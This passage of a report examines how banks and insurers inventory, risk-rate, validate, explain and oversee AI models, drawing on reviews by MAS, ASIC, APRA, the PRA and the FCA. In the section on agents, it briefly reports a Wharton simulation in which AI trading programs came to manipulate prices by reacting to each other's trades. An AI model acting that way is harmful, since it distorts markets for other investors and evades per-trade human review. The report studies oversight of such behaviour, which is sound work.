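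ASIFMA argued that recording full details of every use, model, system and supplier feature would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a minimal set of fields for the rest. As a trade association, ASIFMA has an interest in lighter rules, but the burden is real. Participants at the Oliver Wyman roundtable reported significant increases in headcount as they documented and managed the additional models covered by Britain's model risk principles.

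Short entries for minor uses of AI are a sensible way to save effort. Leaving these uses out altogether is riskier, because without an entry nobody else can check the judgement that a use is minor, or revisit it when the use changes. An entry with only the purpose, the owner and whether the use affects customers would allow that check.

ASIFMA also wanted templates to help smaller firms with their inventories. In March 2026, MAS published an industry handbook, which a consortium of 24 firms produced, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann, explains that the handbook covers both identifying AI use and building an inventory.

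### Keeping the inventory current

Most of the banks that MAS reviewed kept their AI inventory in dedicated software, but a small number still relied on spreadsheets. MAS considered spreadsheets more prone to problems such as outdated records. Unlike a spreadsheet, the software could also automatically track approvals and unresolved issues, and identify which AI systems depend on which others.

If the inventory is only a spreadsheet, a team can launch a model without recording it and face no consequences. A few banks used their inventory systems to set checkpoints at different stages of a model's life. If the bank's technology staff refuse to connect a model to live data until it has an approved entry, the team has a strong reason to create one. The bank can also keep the entry open until the last system has stopped using the model.

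Software alone won't find and record every use of AI. A dedicated system depends on people's memories as much as a spreadsheet does, unless it is connected to purchasing or software releases. A spreadsheet may work well for a small insurer with eight uses of AI and a careful risk manager, but it probably couldn't stay accurate at a bank with several hundred uses across many departments.

An up-to-date inventory also helps when a firm changes its rules. ASIC found that some firms did not necessarily apply updated policies to models already in use. A firm has to know which older models it still has before it can bring them up to a new standard.

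### What reviewers found missing

Some firms in ASIC's review needed extra time to list their AI use cases. ASIC suspected that some of them had no AI inventory, or had recorded their models in several separate registers. A firm might also have needed time because ASIC's definition was broader than its own, but a firm with a good inventory could have produced most of the list fairly quickly.

Firms usually end up with separate registers because each one suits the department that maintains it. A bank's risk department may keep a list of models, its technology department a list of software and its purchasing department a list of suppliers. The same fraud-detection product can then appear under three names, and a tool that an analyst built may not appear on any list. Oberson Abels included decentralised development among FINMA's findings, and the banks at the Oliver Wyman roundtable said their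 many disjointed early pilots had exposed gaps in their inventories.

A firm can miss models even when it has a clear rule and a central register. One firm that ASIC reviewed required staff to register every model covered by its model risk policy, and had built a system to maintain the register and manage each model's life cycle. While preparing its answer to ASIC, the firm found models missing from the register and failures to comply with the system. ASIC concluded that the firm's central oversight remained incomplete.

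ASIC did not report how many models were missing or what they did, so the lapse could have been minor. The gap came to light because a supervisor asked for a list, which is more telling. The firm had a mandatory register but apparently no routine check that would have found the missing models sooner. Still, it could at least measure itself against its own rule. A firm without a register has no missing entries to report, and may look better in a review for that reason.

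An entry can also lack essential facts. In ASIC's review, the type of model was missing for 13% of the use cases in operation, or about 63 of 488. Firms probably left it out more often than that, because ASIC inferred the type from other information where possible. For use cases still in development, the figure was only 2%, or two or three of 124. ASIC did not explain the difference, but firms may know more about what they are building now than about what they bought or built years ago. If so, the sensible time to record such details is before launch, while the developers are still available and the supplier is still trying to win the contract.

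### Staff use outside approved controls

An inventory can list an AI tool correctly and still be wrong about how staff use it. APRA found staff at large Australian institutions using enterprise AI tools outside approved control frameworks. These tools are made for companies, so the problem was wider than employees secretly using consumer chatbots. For example, a firm might approve an assistant for drafting internal notes and then find a team using it to assess customers' hardship applications.

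APRA found that in many cases firms lacked controls that would prevent such use. They relied mainly on telling staff what the policy was, or on detecting breaches afterwards. A policy depends on staff reading it, remembering it and agreeing that it applies to what they are doing. Detection can show a firm where its policy is failing, but it comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. If an employee pastes a customer's medical records into an unapproved service and the firm finds this in a log a week later, the records have already left the firm.

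To prevent harm, a firm can block unapproved services on its network, stop certain kinds of data from leaving, or restrict a tool's access so that it cannot open customer files. But staff who find AI useful and have no permitted way to use it may turn to their own phones, where the firm cannot see what they do. A good approved tool, with a quick way to request new uses, probably helps keep the inventory complete as much as a ban does. APRA commended firms for encouraging staff to experiment with AI, but objected that the experiments appeared poorly matched to the amount of risk the firms had said they would accept.

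APRA did not say how many staff or firms were involved. The firms' own figures would not reliably show how common breaches are either, because a firm with thorough monitoring will detect more breaches than a careless firm that has just as many.

### Estimating how much is missing

A firm can compare two lists of its AI uses to estimate how many it has missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag and release some fish, then see what share of a later catch has tags.

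Suppose a bank's register lists 120 uses of AI. A separate team, working without the register, searches the bank and finds 80 uses, of which 60 also appear in the register. The register therefore contains 60 of the 80 uses that the team found, or 75%. If it contains the same share of all the bank's uses, then 120 is 75% of the total, and the total is

120 × 80 / 60 = 160

| | Found by the search | Not found by the search | Total |
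|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not in the register | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 80 | 80 (estimated) | 160 (estimated) |

The bank has now found 140 different uses, and the method gives an estimate of 20 more that appear on neither list. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 146 to 174 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that the search is as likely to find a use that is in the register as one that is not. This is seldom true. A large credit model with a budget, a project team and a supplier contract is easy to register and easy to find, while both the register and the search tend to miss a script on one analyst's computer. The lists then overlap more than they would if they were independent, so the estimated total is too low.

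The next table shows how large the error can be. This bank actually has 200 uses of AI, half of them easy to see and half hard.

| | True number | In the register | Found by the search | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Hard to see | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

The bank would see the same 120, 80 and 60 as before and would again estimate a total of 160. But the true total is 200, well outside the confidence interval, and the register covers only 60% of the bank's uses. If the bank can sort its uses into the two groups, it can correct the estimate by calculating each group separately. This gives 90 × 60 / 54 = 100 for the easy group and 30 × 20 / 6 = 100 for the hard group. In practice, the bank might separate systems built in-house from purchased software and tools run by individual staff, although no such grouping will be perfect.

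Other mistakes make the estimated total too high. If the search team concentrates on departments with few registered uses, the overlap will be too small. Poor matching has the same effect. If 10 of the 20 uses that seemed to be missing from the register were actually listed under different names, the overlap rises to 70, the estimated total falls to about 137, and the register's estimated coverage rises to 87.5%. Both lists therefore have to use the same definition of AI and the same rule for what counts as one entry. The estimate is meaningless if, for example, the search team counts every agent while the register counts processes.

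The firm that found gaps in its register while answering ASIC had, in effect, made a second list. That list would have been a poor basis for an estimate if the staff who compiled it started from the register and asked the same managers as before. A better second list comes from people and records not used for the first, such as auditors working from network logs and supplier invoices.

Even then, the estimate leaves out any use that neither list could include, such as a chatbot on an employee's own phone. A bank should normally treat 160 as a cautious minimum and 75% as a likely overestimate of how complete its register is. The 20 uses that only the search found may be more useful than either number, because staff can find out where the process failed in each case. For example, nobody may have reviewed a software update, or a team may never have received the form.

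## Rating risk and testing AI before use

Once a firm has recorded a use of AI, it has to decide how much testing the use needs before launch. A bank with several hundred uses cannot spend months of expert time on each, so it sorts them by risk materiality. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because a firm that rates a model too low may skip the tests that would have shown the model needed a higher rating.

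### Impact, complexity and reliance

Most of the banks that MAS reviewed in 2024 rated AI on its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. Impact covers harm to the bank, its customers and others, including financial loss, disruption, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation. A few banks defined impact separately for each function. That makes sense, because a lending team might measure serious harm by the number of customers wrongly refused, and a payments team by hours of disruption.

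Complexity can come from the model itself or from the novelty of its use. A simple model can therefore rate as complex if a bank uses it in an area where the bank has no experience. When rating reliance, banks treated human involvement as lowering the risk.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, most banks applied baseline standards to all their AI and added stricter ones where the rating or type of use required them. Most also had processes for reviewing ratings over time. A rating may become outdated even if the model's code stays the same, for example if the model scores $10 million of loans in its first year and $500 million a few years later.

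Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025 kept the same three dimensions and based the strength of later controls on the risk rating, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's summary, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final guidelines take effect in two stages, so firms in Singapore will probably have to rate their AI a year before they have to meet the testing expectations.

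### One loan model, rated twice

Suppose a bank builds a model to score 12,000 personal loan applications a year. The bank gives each dimension 1 to 3 points and treats a total of 7 or more as high risk. Impact gets 3 points, because wrong refusals hurt applicants and wrong approvals cost the bank money. Complexity gets 2, because the model combines hundreds of small decision trees.

At first, a loan officer uses the score only as advice, reads the whole file and makes the decision. Reliance gets 1 point, the total is 6, and the bank rates the model as medium risk. A year later, the bank wants to decide applications using the score alone. Reliance rises to 3 points, the total to 8 and the rating to high, although the model has not changed.

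The table shows how the controls might change. It combines practices that MAS saw at different banks with some invented details.

| Control | Score advises an officer (medium) | Score decides (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | Peer review by another development team | Independent validation |
| Choice of a complex model | Written justification | Measured comparison with a simpler model |
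| Explanations | Officer sees the main factors behind each score | Bank can also give a refused applicant accurate reasons |
| Fairness | Compare scores and officers' decisions across groups | Compare the model's own decisions across groups |
| Trial | Officers try the model on past applications | Model decides a small number of real applications first |
| Backup | Officers work without the score | Trained staff or an approved simpler model can take over |

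In both roles, the bank has to check the data, test the model on loans that were not used to train it, document the work and keep the inventory entry up to date.

The points for reliance assume that the officer exercises judgement. Suppose the model gives failing scores to 600 applicants a year who would have repaid. If officers spot 400 of them, the bank wrongly refuses 200 people. If officers follow the score in 95% of these cases, the bank wrongly refuses 570, close to the 600 it would refuse if the model decided alone. Before launch the bank can only guess how officers will behave, so it should revisit the rating once it knows how often they depart from the score.

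Adding up points also lets low reliance offset high impact. A more cautious bank could rate any model with 3 points for impact as high risk, so this model would need independent validation from the start. That would cost more, but staff would no longer be tempted to overstate the officer's role to get a lower total.

### Ratings that contradict the policy

A sensible rating method achieves little if staff do not apply it. On 20 and 22 October 2025, the PRA held roundtables for chief risk officers with 21 of the firms it supervises. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), present its own observations on AI and machine learning, the branch of AI in which models learn patterns from data.

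The PRA found cases where firms' policies on model tiering, its term for rating models, did not match their inventories. It gave the example of a policy that sets medium as the minimum complexity for any AI model and an inventory that lists AI models as low. A firm can easily find this kind of error by searching its inventory for entries that break its own rule. The PRA did not disclose how many firms had the problem.

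The PRA also warned that small risks can add up. A bank might use the same technique in 12 loan portfolios, each making up 2% of its lending, and rate every model as low risk. If the technique is flawed, 24% of the bank's lending is affected. Someone therefore has to review the ratings together as well as individually.

The PRA expects boards to set a model risk appetite, meaning the amount and types of model risk the firm will accept. It suggested that firms do this before they deploy AI, and link the appetite to the events that trigger a new validation. In the loan example, the board could decide that no model may refuse applicants by itself unless the bank can explain each refusal. Developers would then know the limit before choosing a model. If the board sets the limit after launch, staff have a strong incentive to propose a limit that the existing model meets.

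### Independent validation and peer review

One of the banks MAS reviewed required independent validation of all its AI and varied the depth of validation with the AI's risk rating. Most of the others required it only for AI with higher risk materiality and used peer review for the rest.

A peer reviewer is usually another developer, often from a different team in the same unit. They may know the technique better than a validator and can catch coding errors, unsuitable data and missing tests. But the two developers may report to the same manager, who wants the model launched. Peer review is a reasonable way to save effort on a tool that sorts IT incidents, but it is much weaker protection for a loan applicant. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model is rated medium or high risk.

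Validators need enough documentation to repeat the developers' work. At most of the banks this included the data sources, code, settings and random seeds used in training. Developers and validators also had to agree in advance on what counted as acceptable performance, because otherwise developers could build a model and then choose a measure on which it did well.

Choosing a performance measure involves a judgement about harm. A model that catches more fraud will usually also stop more honest payments. A bank that looks only at the fraud a model misses may approve one that blocks thousands of its customers' cards.

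Banks in Singapore also tested models by varying the inputs to see how much the output changed, looking for patterns in the errors, and trying extreme or unexpected cases. Some deliberately attacked their models, a practice known as red teaming.

The PRA doubted that routine tests are enough. For example, if a bank takes both its training and test data from existing customers, neither set includes newcomers to the country, so a model can pass the test and still fail for them. The PRA added that firms often test models on clean data and then use them on messy data, which makes the test results too optimistic. Testing on loans from a later period, as some banks in Singapore did, helps show whether a model still works when conditions change, but not whether it works for groups missing from the data.

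### Comparing the model with a simpler one

Some banks in Singapore made developers measure how much a complex model improved on a simpler one, called a challenger. Suppose a bank tests both models on 10,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. Each model selects 8,000 borrowers. They agree on 7,600, and each picks 400 whom the other rejects.

| | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by both models | 7,600 | 260 |
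| Selected only by the simple model | 400 | 60 |
| Selected only by the complex model | 400 | 40 |

The simple model's selection has 320 defaults and the complex model's has 300. If each default costs $5,000, the complex model saves $100,000. But the difference comes from only 800 borrowers, so chance could account for much of it. The standard error of the difference is about √(400 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 400 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 9.3 defaults. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 fewer defaults, or a saving of about $10,000 to $190,000.

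The bank must then weigh this uncertain saving against the cost of validating, explaining and monitoring the complex model. The PRA told the 21 firms that simpler or more established techniques may be more suitable or reliable where AI improves performance only a little. For fraud detection or reading scanned documents, the gain may be large enough to justify the complex model.

### Explaining a model's scores

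All the banks MAS reviewed had added explainability to their development standards. A global explanation identifies the inputs that matter most to a model overall, and a local one identifies those behind a single result. Some banks set minimum levels of explainability for each type of use, and credit decisions could face the strictest requirements. Other banks let a model's users and owners choose an acceptable level and justify it, which is riskier because the owner usually wants the model to be used.

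SHAP and LIME are two common tools for explaining a model's results. SHAP calculates each input's average contribution to the result across all combinations of the other inputs. LIME explains a complex model's result in one case by fitting a simple model around that case. Some banks in Singapore had lists of approved methods.

The PRA told firms that tools that try to isolate each input's effect on a model are likely to mislead them about which inputs matter. These tools assume that inputs vary independently, which they seldom do in lending. For example, a larger loan normally has a larger monthly repayment, but to isolate the effect of the loan amount, a tool may pair a $50,000 loan with a $100 repayment. No one would make such an application, so firms can learn little from the model's response about how it treats real ones.

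The PRA based the warning on Bank of England research. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) created two artificial datasets in which they knew how much each of 50 inputs mattered. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. They trained four types of model on each, applied four explanation methods, and compared the methods' rankings of the inputs with the true ranking. They repeated this 500 times.

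They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and d is the gap between an input's true rank and its estimated rank. A value of 1 means identical order. Suppose there are five inputs, and a tool ranks the truly most important one third, moves the second and third up one place each, and swaps the last two. The squared gaps add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

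Agreement was close to 1 when the inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, but a refused applicant wants to know what the model did. If a model learned to rely on the monthly repayment instead of the loan amount, an explanation that named the repayment would be right about the model but count as an error in the experiment. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the models rather than the tools. In either case, a bank can't safely use the ranking to show that its model has learned the true causes of default.

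Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs, such as all those about past borrowing, and explaining each group's effect. They also suggest changing the inputs to see how the result responds. For a refused applicant, the bank could test whether it would have approved a smaller loan with a correspondingly smaller repayment. This gives the applicant something to act on without requiring a ranking.

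### Testing for bias

For uses that could significantly affect individuals, most of the banks in Singapore formally assessed whether AI would systematically disadvantage some groups. They generally started with a list of protected attributes, such as gender, race and age, and checked whether the model used any of them. They then identified the groups at risk and, where necessary, measured the disadvantage and justified the use of the attribute. One way to justify it is to compare the model's performance with and without the attribute, and weigh the difference against the harm.

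Removing an attribute such as gender from a model's inputs is not enough to prevent bias, because other inputs can stand in for it. Cickovic and Serafino cite the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. A bank therefore has to compare results between groups.

An overall error rate that may look acceptable can hide a difference between groups. Suppose 10,000 applicants would repay their loans, and the model wrongly refuses 1,200 of them, or 12%. If 8,000 of these applicants belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, the wrong refusals could be 800 in A and 400 in B. The model would then wrongly refuse 10% of group A and 20% of group B, making an applicant who would repay twice as likely to be turned away if they belong to group B.

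The bank also has to choose what to equalise between groups, such as approval rates or error rates. If 90% of applicants in one group would repay and 80% in another, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90% and 80%, so approval rates would differ even though it made no mistakes. To make the rates equal, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. Testing cannot settle this choice, so it is better for the bank to make it openly before anyone sees the results.

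### Risk to the firm and risk to the customer

In Australia, about half of the 23 firms that ASIC reviewed had updated their risk policies for AI, but some of the new documents covered only generative AI, and others offered principles without clear standards. Most of the remaining firms relied on existing documents such as IT policies and codes of conduct, and it was not always clear that this was a deliberate choice.

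Only 12 of the 23 firms had AI documents that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and very few raised bias before ASIC asked about it. Bias was probably less relevant to some of their uses of AI, but one firm told ASIC it did not test for bias. Some others knew their data might be biased but did not appear to check regularly for unequal results.

Some firms missed harm to customers because they focused on risks to the firm. The firms that used overseas models to verify customers' identities had identified the risk of letting a fraudster through, and had staff review anyone who failed the check. But they overlooked the risk that the models would wrongly fail genuine customers from groups that the training data might not represent well.

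Manual review reduces that harm but doesn't remove it, because the customer still has to wait and may give up. In other cases, ASIC noticed that firms had recognised that a customer could contest a wrong result but had overlooked customers who would abandon the transaction, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. These customers don't appear in complaint figures, so a firm has to count the people who drop out after a failed check.

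Another firm found that its model underestimated the risk of one group of customers. It adjusted the model's settings, which raised the prices it offered to the group. The firm later introduced other assessments and acknowledged that, based on their results, some of these customers might qualify for a lower price, but it still used the adjusted model's output. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered the effect on those customers in light of its duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

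Such a correction can look right to the firm. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of 1,000 borrowers will default, and 6% do. The firm raises everyone's price to match a 6% risk. If 800 of the borrowers actually have a 4% risk and 200 have a 14% risk, the average is now correct, but the firm overcharges the 800 and undercharges the 200. The firm would not see the problem in its total losses and income.

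### The credit model that nobody could explain

ASIC's most detailed case is the lender with the black-box credit model, one of the two firms whose governance lagged behind their use of AI. The lender had 10 AI use cases and no risk ratings. The model's score was one input into credit decisions, and it could lead the firm to refuse an applicant or lend them less.

A senior committee received an internal report on the model about 10 months after its launch. According to the report, the developers had built it with "limited understanding" of a supplier's platform. Critical parts of the documentation were missing, governance was poor and there was no proper monitoring process. The firm could not explain the variables in the model or how they affected an applicant's score.

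The report also described the model as stable but acknowledged that the firm had little ability to monitor it. Even a stable model can be wrong about the same people every month, so stability offers little reassurance. The report proposed revising the model so that the firm could explain, document and govern it. The firm took several more months to replace the model with a simpler one whose scores it could explain.

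The firm deserves some credit for writing a frank report and acting on it, but a validator could have found every fault in the report before launch. The documentation was incomplete, the developers did not understand the platform, and nobody could explain why an applicant got a particular score. The firm had no risk ratings, so nothing triggered such a check.

The firm probably used the model on applicants for about a year or more. ASIC did not report how many people the firm refused in that time, or whether the simpler model would have treated them differently. The firm could have found out by running the simpler model on the old applications, and could then have contacted anyone it had wrongly refused.

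### Old models under new policies

A firm that improves its AI policy may not apply it to models already in use. One firm that ASIC reviewed had begun to require staff to consider whether to tell customers about AI. ASIC asked how it had done this for a model that directly affected people making insurance claims. The firm replied that it had weighed the pros and cons when it created the model several years earlier, but without a formal process. It had not applied the new policy to existing models.

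A firm that applies new standards only to new launches exempts the models that have had the longest time to affect customers. These could be a large share of its AI, since about 43% of the use cases in ASIC's review were at least two years old. Reassessing every model at once would overwhelm the validators, so a firm can first rate the risk of its old models, then review the high-risk ones within a fixed period and leave the others until their next change or scheduled review.

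### What firms say about validation

The PRA's October 2025 slides ended with questions to the firms about their difficulties and the guidance they needed, but the PRA did not publish the answers. The Bank of England (2026) did summarise what firms said at three separate roundtables in late 2025, for large international banks, other banks and insurers.

Several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. They argued that firms could no longer depend on understanding how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results of the whole system, and on limiting what it can do. Participants also said that cautious risk functions might be delaying AI projects, but disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. They attributed the caution partly to a shortage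 of AI skills and partly to a wish to be able to prove compliance.

Firms that want to launch AI faster would benefit from an easier test, but research by Cickovic and Serafino supports part of their argument. It found that popular explanation tools perform poorly even on a simple artificial dataset. Testing a model's results can also show a bank that the model wrongly refuses twice as many good applicants from one group as from another.

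Testing an AI system's results cannot fully replace explaining its decisions. A refused applicant needs a reason, and a low average error rate does not provide one. Tests also cover only the situations testers thought to include, and a system that writes text or takes actions can meet far more situations than a model that scores loans. APRA asks for both approaches. It expects firms to assess risks comprehensively before deployment and throughout the AI's life, and to take account of explainability and possible effects on customers when monitoring it.

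## Human checks on AI decisions

Tests before launch can't cover every case an AI system will handle, so firms usually also involve a person in its decisions. Most of the firms ASIC reviewed said most of their models had a human in the loop, but what that person did varied widely.

### What the person does

At some firms, a person made each decision, with the model's output as one piece of evidence. At others, the model handled ordinary cases and staff saw only the exceptions. Some firms counted helping to train the model, or testing it periodically, as a human check. ASIC also described staff who did a final check of outputs, such as an estimate of an applicant's income or a suggested reply to a customer. Other models ran automatically within limits that people had set, such as a minimum score for a loan.

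| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case with the model's help | Facts in the file that the model misread or never received | Small biases spread over many cases |
| A person checks a finished output | Wrong figures, invented facts, unsuitable wording | Things the output leaves out |
| Exceptions go to a person | Mistakes among the cases the model refers | Mistakes among the cases it does not refer |
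| People set limits in advance | Results outside the limits | Wrong results inside the limits |
| People take part in training | Wrong labels and poor examples in the data | Anything that changes after launch |
| People test the model periodically | Drift and differences between groups | Harm that happens before the next test |

A loan officer who reads a payslip may notice that the model counted a one-off bonus as regular income, but is unlikely to notice that it wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants in one group and 10% in another. If the officer handles 50 files a month and 10 come from the first group, they might see two wrong refusals from that group, which is too few to reveal a pattern. Someone testing a year of the bank's decisions could easily find the pattern, but only after the bank had refused those applicants.

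Having a model refer cases to staff works only if it refers the right ones. Some firms in ASIC's review used models that sent a transaction to a person when the predicted likelihood of fraud passed a threshold. Suppose such a model screens 10,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent, and refers 400, including 40 of the frauds. Reviewers never see the other 10 frauds. Checking a random 500 of the payments the model let through would find an average of only about 0.5 frauds, so the firm will learn more about missed fraud from customers who report missing money.

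Firms sometimes cited human oversight as a defence against risks that the human reviewer could not see. ASIC noted that a marketing model could select customers for whom a product was not designed, which could breach Australian rules on product distribution. Firms generally had not identified this risk, and when ASIC raised it, they pointed to existing controls or to a human in the loop. But someone who approves the wording of an advertisement, for example, may never see the list of people who will receive it.

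Some firms had made a person accountable, in writing, for every decision that involved AI. This establishes who must answer for a mistake but does not help that person find one. ASIC judged human oversight insufficient in some cases, particularly where firms did not fully understand their models. Its example was the lender with the black-box credit model.

### How much firms automate

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning they could make a range of decisions alone but were designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

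DIGIT reported that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full version of the 2026 survey used AI agents to support human decisions. It also reported that 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which could start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. The figures add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent.

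The 2% in the 2024 survey is a share of use cases and the 2% in the 2026 survey is a share of firms, so the two figures can't be compared to tell whether anything changed.

Another survey gives a very different impression. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The two surveys' results may differ mainly because of what "autonomy" means, since an agent that acts within predefined rules is autonomous in the sense that nobody has to approve each action. By that definition, at least 46% of the British firms had autonomous agents. A board told that its firm's agents have "limited autonomy" should ask which actions they can complete before anyone reviews them.

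### Between generative AI and the customer

When MAS reviewed banks in Singapore in mid-2024, it found that they kept people between generative AI and customers. ASIC had seen similar caution in Australia a few months earlier. In the few cases where firms there used generative AI to interact with customers, they kept it within narrow limits, for example by vetting a chatbot's responses beforehand.

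Some firms have since removed that person. In the 2026 British survey, 16% of the firms that answered in full, or about 17, used agents for automated communications with customers. The share was 34% including firms that planned to do so within a year. These messages could range from payment reminders to answers about rejected insurance claims, so the figure is a rough guide to the risk.

Firms are more reluctant to let agents move money or settle a customer's case. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times story, that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. *AI regulation in financial services*, an article by the law firm BCLP, described an insurance underwriting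 process at the Lloyd's Market Association in which AI assists and human underwriters remain central to the decision.

A person approving trades one at a time might miss price manipulation because each trade may look fine on its own. 凤凰网 also described a simulation by Wharton business school researchers in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs did not communicate, but they could gradually end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. Someone would have to look at many trades together, probably from several firms, to notice this.

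### How many errors remain

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 30 of them (3%) wrong. Reviewers read every file and catch 60% of the errors, so they correct 18 and miss 12.

The bank then improves the AI and uses it for more kinds of loan. It now decides 10,000 applications a month and gets only 1% wrong, which is 100 errors. The same staff can read only a tenth of the files. If they choose files at random, they come across about 10 errors and catch 6, so 94 remain. In general,

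errors remaining = N × e × (1 − r × c)

where N is the number of files, e is the AI's error rate, r is the share of files that reviewers read and c is the share of errors they catch in those files.

The AI now makes a third as many errors per file, and each applicant's risk of a wrong decision has fallen from 1.2% to 0.94%. A report that gave only rates would show an improvement, but nearly eight times as many people now receive wrong decisions because the bank handles many more applications. The AI accounts for all of the fall in risk, since reviewers now correct only 6% of its errors, down from 60%. The bank can still truthfully tell a supervisor that it has a human in the loop.

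Reviewers may catch more errors by reading every file, even if they miss more of the errors in the files they read. If the bank has four reviewers who each spend 140 hours a month on files, they have about 34 minutes per file when they read 1,000, but just over 3 minutes when they read all 10,000. If they caught only 20% of the errors at the faster speed, they would still catch 20, compared with 6 when they read 1,000 files, because they would read every file that contains an error.

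Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, however. The next table assumes that they wrongly reverse 2% of the correct decisions they read.

| | 1,000 files, all read | 10,000 files, a tenth read | 10,000 files, all read quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 18 | 6 | 20 |
| AI errors remaining | 12 | 94 | 80 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers reverse | 19 | 20 | 198 |
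| Wrong decisions after review | 31 | 114 | 278 |

On these assumptions, even the careful review of 1,000 files leaves one more wrong decision than the AI made. The review may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are more serious than those it adds. But a bank that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate their accuracy. The bank could ask a second person to confirm each reversal, which would add only 37 checks in the first column.

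The bank could also choose more carefully which files to review. If it could identify a tenth of the files that contained half of the errors, reviewers would see 50 errors and catch 30, leaving 70. To do this, the bank might send reviewers the cases in which the AI's estimate was least certain or the applicant's documents disagreed. It would still need to have some files reviewed at random, since otherwise nobody would discover the errors the AI made with confidence.

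### What makes a check effective

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the AI. A claims handler who sees only the AI's summary of a medical report cannot tell if it omits an earlier injury. The handler needs the report itself, and should know which kinds of document the system has misread before.

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 81% of firms using AI had some method for explaining its results, and 64% used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. The PRA has warned that such tools can mislead when a model's inputs are related, so reviewers shouldn't treat a list of the "main factors" behind a score as proof that the score is right.

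How much a reviewer needs to know about a model depends on its output. Anyone with the invoice can check whether AI copied the total correctly. But the file contains no correct credit score to compare the AI's score with, so the reviewer needs to know what the score measures, which data went into it and for whom it works badly. Many firms could not give reviewers this information. In 2024, 46% of British firms only partly understood their AI, mainly because of suppliers' models. In the 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网, only 24% said that they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth.

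Australian licensees are legally required to have adequate human resources, and ASIC advises them to consider whether they have staff who understand the AI and can review what it produces. A firm that replaces experienced underwriters with cheaper reviewers may weaken the check even if it keeps the same number of people. Skills can also fade, so someone who has approved AI assessments for three years may no longer be able to make a good assessment alone.

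Agreeing with the AI is usually quicker than disagreeing, so time pressure can discourage officers from overriding it. An officer with a target of 20 files an hour has three minutes for each, and an override that requires a written explanation could take as long as several files. Managers can reduce this pressure by leaving overrides out of productivity targets.

The reviewer also needs authority to overrule the AI. An officer who needs a manager's signature to overrule the AI, but not to agree with it, has a reason to agree in doubtful cases. Still, the bank has a good reason to check reversals, as the worked example shows. A fair compromise is to have a second person review a sample of the agreements as well, so that either decision may be questioned.

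People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it, a habit known as automation bias. As a precaution, a bank can have reviewers record their own decision on some files before they see the AI's. This takes longer, but it gives the bank an independent decision to compare with the AI's.

Finally, the bank should record every override, with the reviewer's name, the reason and the eventual outcome. The override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a rate of 1% could come from an excellent model or from reviewers who approve almost everything. The reasons are more useful. If ten officers independently write "bonus counted as salary", they have found a fault that the developers can fix.

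Loan outcomes are also uneven evidence of how well officers check AI decisions. If an officer approves an applicant the AI rejected, the bank eventually learns whether that person repays, but if the officer upholds the rejection, it never learns whether the person would have repaid. The bank can therefore identify overly generous officers from its records much sooner than officers who let wrong rejections stand.

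### Combining people with automated checks

Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* is a law firm's note on a global survey of regulators, firms and suppliers. According to the survey, "traditional manual oversight" does not suit AI, and errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated. The loan example supports the point about manual oversight when volumes are high, because reading every file soon becomes impossible. Firms still need people to decide what counts as an error and to deal with cases that no rule anticipated.

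The FCA tested generative AI for consumers in two pilot projects. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), the FCA concluded that language models have strong potential to simplify complex information, but that checking their output takes both human judgement and automated tools. For example, a program could compare every interest rate in a draft letter with the bank's records in seconds, but a person is better placed to judge whether a recently bereaved customer would understand the letter.

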